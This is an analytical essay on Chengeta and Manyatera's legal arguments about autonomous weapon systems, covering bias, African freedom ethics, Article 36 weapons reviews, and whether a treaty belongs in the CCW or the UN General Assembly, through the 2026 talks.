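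States discussed bias in the GGE in May 2023. The Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias in the group's draft report. Canada wanted the text to mention ethnicity, gender, age and disability. Costa Rica, Panama and Mexico supported the point, and Mexico wanted the draft to call for preventing bias rather than mitigating it. The next day's draft did not mention race. The final report encouraged states to reduce "unintended bias" in AI and automation bias in operators, but did not specify whom the bias might harm. This supports Chengeta's complaint that the talks treat AWS as neutral technology.

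### African freedom ethics

Chengeta and Manyatera think a deeper reason for this neglect is that states measure AWS almost entirely against IHL. They coin the term "African freedom ethics" for the values of freedom from violence, domination and discrimination. They find these values in Thabo Mbeki's 1996 speech "I am an African", in the African Union's programme for "silencing the guns", and in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which says nothing can justify one people's domination of another.

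At a colloquium in Bruges in 2020, one of the two suggested that IHL might lack some African values, and another scholar asked which ones. In reply, the two accept that the rules of IHL have counterparts in African custom. They object to making IHL the only test because it sets aside who started a war and why, which mattered most to peoples whom stronger powers conquered. They argue that *jus ad bellum* and human rights law express the missing values better.

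The article supports this with history. Twelve states negotiated the first Geneva Convention in 1864. The article says that the same powers met in Berlin twenty years later to partition Africa, and that every African country was still under colonial rule in 1949, when states negotiated the present Geneva Conventions. It argues that telling African governments now that their concerns count only if they fit IHL is an epistemic injustice, meaning that it wrongs people by discounting what they know.

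Some of this history is wrong. Egypt and Ethiopia took part in the 1949 conference, and one of the article's footnotes describes African participation as "limited", not absent. Switzerland, which hosted the 1864 meeting, was not at Berlin. The article also states that most of these powers kept slavery until as late as 1948, but France abolished it in 1848. Still, Africans had no say in 1864 and very little in 1949.

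The more serious omission is the conference that produced the Additional Protocols between 1974 and 1977. Most of Africa was independent by then, and African states took part, while liberation movements attended without a vote. Article 1(4) of the first protocol, which these states pressed for, classifies wars against colonial domination, alien occupation and racist regimes as international armed conflicts. A captured guerrilla whom the colonial government would have called a criminal could therefore claim to be a prisoner of war. In 2016 Chengeta linked the protocols to wars of self-determination. Ten years later, he and Manyatera cite Article 1(4) only to show that the CCW does not apply outside armed conflict, and they conclude that IHL contains no African freedom values. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Article 1(4). They could reply that the United States has refused to ratify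 the protocol, partly because of this article, and that IHL still applies regardless of whether a war is just.

There is also a case for applying IHL regardless of whose cause is just. Chengeta and Manyatera trace the split between *jus ad bellum* and IHL to the age of imperial expansion, but they also explain that under the older doctrine of just war, a side without a just cause had no rights at all. Colonial governments rarely doubted their own cause, so rebels are safer under rules that protect both sides equally.

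On race, the authors say that IHL has no elaborate rules against discrimination. That is fair, but it does have some rules. Article 3 common to the Geneva Conventions requires humane treatment of people out of the fighting, without adverse distinction based on race or colour, and Additional Protocol I makes apartheid a grave breach. These rules mostly protect people whom a party to the conflict already holds. Using a weapon that treated men as fighters because of their skin colour would violate the separate rule that attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters.

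A weapon might instead mistake civilians for fighters twice as often in one ethnic group as in another. IHL requires attackers to take feasible precautions and prohibits attacks expected to cause excessive harm, but it doesn't clearly require that mistakes fall equally on both groups. Human rights law does prohibit this kind of discrimination, which is a good reason to include it in the discussion, and that reason doesn't depend on the paper's account of 1864.

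The article came out in May 2026, but most of its evidence about governments dates from 2021, and it describes a December 2021 meeting of the GGE as recent. The disagreement among governments doesn't divide neatly between former colonies and the West. At the 2021 meeting, Israel and India, which was a colony until 1947, both opposed mentioning human rights law in the group's report. In 2023, Canada was among the states asking for stronger language on ethnicity.

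### The African Group and Resolution 473

African governments have made some of these arguments too. In statements to the CCW in 2018, the African Group said that AWS were inconsistent with ubuntu and with silencing the guns, and that it was "inhumane, abhorrent, repugnant" for humans to give up control to machines. Some of the group's members had gone further than others. That April, Chengeta wrote a newspaper article urging South Africa to join Algeria, Egypt, Ghana, Uganda and Zimbabwe in seeking a ban, according to the University of Pretoria's *South Africa should lead effort to ban slaughterbots* (2018).

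In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which interprets the African Charter, adopted the African Group's language in Resolution 473 on AI, robotics and emerging technologies. The resolution expresses concern about autonomous systems that lack meaningful human control. It asks the world, when writing rules for AI, to take African values seriously, including ubuntu and freedom from domination and racial discrimination. It also calls on states to make human control a principle of human rights law, and refers to a "global epistemic injustice". The wording is so close to Chengeta's that the resolution may not be independent support for his views, but it shows that an African institution was willing to adopt them.

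The resolution also called for a study of what these technologies mean for human rights in Africa, and Chengeta leads that study. The Midlands State University article quotes the resolution at length but reports no findings from the study, and it is unclear how far the work has progressed.

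## Weapons reviews, a new treaty and where to negotiate it

Governments already have a procedure for deciding whether a new weapon is lawful, but Chengeta thinks it leaves out most of what is wrong with AWS. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that is developing or acquiring a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state does this review itself, usually through military or defence ministry lawyers. No international body checks the result, and the state doesn't have to publish it.

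If the weapon would break the law however anyone used it, it is illegal per se. More often a weapon is lawful in some settings and unlawful in others, and the reviewer can attach conditions, such as using it only at sea. In their Midlands State University article, Chengeta and Manyatera give three grounds on which a reviewer can find a weapon illegal per se:

- It is indiscriminate by nature, because nobody can aim it at a specific military target or confine its effects to one.
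- It causes superfluous injury, meaning suffering that serves no military purpose.
- It causes serious damage to the environment. (The protocol sets a higher bar, since the damage must be widespread, long-term and severe.)

Suppose a government reviews a drone that searches a desert for tanks and attacks them with an ordinary warhead. Its software recognises tanks reliably and few civilians live nearby, so an operator can direct it at military targets. Tank crews suffer the same injuries as from any anti-tank missile, and the desert recovers. The drone passes on all three grounds because they concern a weapon's effects on people and places, not whether a person decided to attack.

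Some AWS would fail a weapons review. The ICRC warns that the effects of an AWS are inherently unpredictable, because its user does not choose or know the specific target, or exactly when and where it will strike. Existing law already prohibits a weapon so unpredictable that nobody could direct it at a military target. Chengeta therefore needs new law mainly for AWS that work well.

In *Ethical standards as gap-fillers in the legal governance of autonomous weapon systems*, Chengeta compares Article 36 to a net and asks whether a "sinister weapon" could slip through. He suspects that reviewers wrongly assume that existing law is adequate and that weapons raise only legal issues. He proposes identifying the missing ethical standards and turning them into legal principles, so that reviewers would not be applying their own morals. But he counts the absence of anything that "arguably ought to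 be there" as a gap, and people who are satisfied with the current law will not agree that anything is missing.

Chengeta has also written an article on whether AWS fall under Article 36. This is open to some doubt because the provision covers weapons and "means or method of warfare", which fighters use, while a machine that picks its own targets does part of a fighter's job. But exempting AWS would remove a safeguard, since nobody conducts legal reviews of soldiers. It would also fit badly with Chengeta's view that a commander cannot answer for an AWS as if it were a subordinate. The GGE has treated reviews as applying to AWS.

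### The 2026 recommendations

Chengeta and Manyatera make six recommendations. States should give *jus ad bellum*, IHL and IHRL equal weight in deciding whether to accept AWS. They should add grounds of illegality drawn from *jus ad bellum* and IHRL, covering threats to peace and racial or religious discrimination. They should recognise meaningful human control as a human rights principle, as Resolution 473 proposed, and adopt a binding treaty against using AWS without such control. They should negotiate this treaty through the UN General Assembly instead of the CCW. They should also adopt a Principle Against Discrimination and Oppression for AI in general.

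The treaty would prohibit uncontrolled weapons, not all autonomy. A drone could still fly itself to an area and identify a possible target if a person then decided whether to attack. Chengeta's strict test of control would leave no AWS lawful under the treaty, but a government with a looser test could sign the same treaty and keep some. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, prefers to prohibit some AWS and regulate others, which a 2025 draft resolution of the UN General Assembly calls a "two-tier approach". A joint appeal by the UN and the Red Cross in August 2026 also called for less than a blanket ban, according to Associated Press' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026).

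Making human control a human rights principle would help in practice because the principle would apply to police as well as armies, and because people can take complaints to human rights courts and commissions, whereas the CCW has no court.

The Principle Against Discrimination and Oppression is the least developed of the six. It would cover how people develop, use and make policy on AI, and its stated purpose is to bring diversity and inclusion into policymaking. The two lawyers don't explain what would breach it or who would judge. An army could consult widely about a weapon and still build one that mistakes civilians for fighters more often in one ethnic group than in others. A limit on that difference in error rates would probably protect people better than a general principle.

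### Would the new grounds work?

The discrimination ground is easier to defend, and it may need less new law than Chengeta and Manyatera suppose. They treat the three IHL rules as the whole test, but Article 36 also refers to "any other rule of international law" that applies to the state. A reviewer could therefore already consider a treaty against racial discrimination. Reviewers could also test software for racial bias. The words "per se" are a problem, though, because engineers can retrain a program, so a reviewer would usually be rejecting one version of a weapon and not the whole type.

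The aggression ground is harder to apply. Chengeta and Manyatera argue that a weapon should be illegal per se if it makes it easy for one state to violate another's territory, or for one people to dominate another. Bombers, long-range missiles and aircraft carriers also make this easy, so the ground would need a threshold, which Chengeta and Manyatera don't offer.

The same weapon may also help a weak state defend itself. A small country can afford minicomputers like those in the Zaporizhzhia drones much more easily than fighter jets. A ban would make that country less safe if it gave up AWS and its larger neighbour did not.

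Some governments appear to think this way. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 states that abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on AWS. Russia had invaded Ukraine and alarmed the other five. They may have had other reasons for abstaining, but in 2025 Poland and the three Baltic states cited the threat from Russia when they decided to leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

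Chengeta and Manyatera could respond by letting only the defender use AWS. But then AWS would not be illegal per se, because their legality would depend on who used them. This would also weaken the rule that IHL binds both sides equally. Nearly every government at war claims to be defending itself, so each would allow itself the weapon and deny it to the enemy. Some of the article's wording comes close to judging AWS by their user, such as its description of them as tools for "those who have historically dominated and exploited African people".

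A ban that applied to everyone would preserve equal treatment, as the ban on chemical weapons does, though a weak defender might still lose more by it. States can weigh that disadvantage when they negotiate a treaty, and danger to peace is a normal reason for arms control. Danger to peace is much less suitable as a question for an Article 36 review, because a defence ministry lawyer would have to conclude that the ministry's own government could not be trusted with the weapon.

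### The case that existing law is enough

The American legal scholar Michael Schmitt argues that critics of AWS confuse whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone has used it unlawfully. Rifles are lawful even though soldiers have murdered people with them. On this view, the tank-hunting drone is a lawful weapon in the desert. A commander who sends it into a town where it cannot tell tanks from lorries violates existing targeting rules, and no new treaty is needed to establish that.

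Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors, object to a ban on more practical grounds. They argue that autonomy develops in small steps, from a missile that steers itself to one that picks a ship out of a convoy, so a ban would have to draw a line somewhere along a gradual scale. They also argue that the governments most likely to misuse AWS are the least likely to obey a ban. They would rather have states develop common standards through weapons reviews and published policies, and keep open the possibility that AWS will spare civilians.

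The British government took a similar position in the GGE in 2021, saying that IHL and the existing framework for developing, buying and using weapons "are capable of sufficiently regulating new capabilities". The United States broadly agreed.

These arguments are strong against the claim that AWS operate in a legal vacuum, but less convincing about reviews. Few states are known to conduct reviews regularly, and when a state keeps the results secret, outsiders cannot tell how strict the review was. An army may also update a weapon's software after the review, and has to decide for itself whether the change is large enough to require another. The ICRC supports reviews but told the GGE in 2019 that "they are not a substitute" for internationally agreed limits.

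A reviewer also has to apply the law as it is, so a favourable review doesn't show that the law is good enough. In 1988 lawyers for the US Army concluded that blinding enemy soldiers with lasers would be lawful. Seven years later states banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. This example supports Chengeta's view that new law is needed, but not his view on where to make it, because states adopted the ban in the CCW.

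### The CCW or the General Assembly

Chengeta objects to how the CCW reaches decisions, as well as to its limit to armed conflict. In *Autonomous Armed Drones and the Challenges to Multilateral Consensus on Value-Based Regulation*, he draws on his own experience of the GGE to argue that consensus protects powerful states.

His best example is the GGE's eleven guiding principles. In August 2019 most states wanted to make meaningful human control one of them. The United States resisted, and the group's report referred to "human–machine interaction" instead. Chengeta points out that the majority had not tried to exclude the phrase the Americans preferred, so the report could have included both. A paragraph in an earlier draft had warned that AWS might worsen racial and gender discrimination. According to Chengeta, no state objected to the paragraph during the discussion, but it was missing from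 the version delegates received that evening. South Africa and Canada asked why, but the paragraph was not restored.

Chengeta and Manyatera also criticise the principle that endorses the CCW's balance between humanitarian concerns and "military necessity", a phrase they consider to be often a euphemism for imperialism. This is too sweeping, since in IHL necessity never excuses breaking a rule and often limits what an army may do. Their point about procedure is better, because the CCW, where any member can block a decision, has endorsed itself as the forum for deciding the issue.

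An Assembly treaty might not include the major military powers. In February 2020 Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that states without AWS could probably pass a treaty by vote, and asked what effect it would have. Chengeta answers that a treaty creates a norm that others can use to shame states outside it. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, but under Barack Obama it gave up using anti-personnel mines almost everywhere.

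Later events make this example less encouraging. Chengeta notes that Donald Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020. The later departures of Poland and the Baltic states show that even members can change their minds. Chengeta adds that a treaty's rules may in time become customary law and bind all states, but he accepts that this is less likely where a state persistently objects, as the United States and Russia probably would.

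He also wonders why those two countries should be able to stop others from choosing which treaties to negotiate. They can do so only inside the CCW. Other states negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons through the General Assembly, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it. South Africa's foreign minister, Lamola (2026), still presents it as a success in *2026 High-Level Segment of the Conference on Disarmament*, praising its "inclusive multilateral process".

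The Arms Trade Treaty is a more hopeful precedent. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that required consensus, and within a week the UN General Assembly adopted it by a vote. Britain, France and China have since joined. But while the United States, Britain and France voted for that treaty, a ban on AWS would start with much less support from the major powers.

The Assembly's clearest advantage is its wider mandate. In the UN General Assembly's December resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), states affirmed that the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law all apply to AWS. Every UN member also has a seat in the Assembly, while more than sixty have not joined the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) reports that an earlier resolution arranged talks in New York for 2025, the first open to all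 states.

The better forum depends on what the treaty is for. A treaty meant to restrain Russia or the United States in war needs their agreement, which is probably more likely in the CCW, though the chance is slim. For policing, the CCW is no use even if all its members agree. An Assembly treaty would bind the police of any government that joined it, whether or not Russia did. Much of Chengeta's argument about race concerns policing, and for that purpose he is right to prefer the Assembly.

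### The talks in 2026

The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted its first resolution on AWS in November 2023, by 164 votes to 5, according to Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). Support has barely changed since. The committee's 2025 resolution received 156 votes and its 2026 resolution received 163, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly, which votes after the committee, passed the 2025 resolution by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

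Governments can vote for these resolutions without agreeing to start negotiating a treaty. The 2025 text called on the CCW to finish drafting the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. Fewer governments support firmer steps. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted just over 70 that would negotiate on the basis of the GGE's draft, up from 42 a year earlier.

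South Africa called for a treaty in October 2026. Patel (2026), in *SA calls for global treaty to regulate military AI and autonomous weapons*, reported that the country wanted governance and accountability to keep pace with technology. In a 2018 newspaper appeal, Chengeta had also asked South Africa to ban fully autonomous weapons in its own law, according to the University of Pretoria. South Africa's call is broader than his because it includes other military uses of AI, but it may be weaker, since regulating a weapon can mean allowing it under conditions.

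The GGE had been working since 2023 on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal AWS, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The CCW's Review Conference, where members review the treaty every few years, met in Geneva that November. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that Guterres urged states in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

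Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama unsuccessfully proposed opening negotiations on rules for AWS. On 21 November the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and adds that the agreement left open whether any future measures would bind states. Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

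The states that want a treaty can now continue talks in the CCW for two more years or take the matter to the General Assembly, as Chengeta recommends. The United States and Russia have no veto there, but they would not have to sign the resulting treaty.
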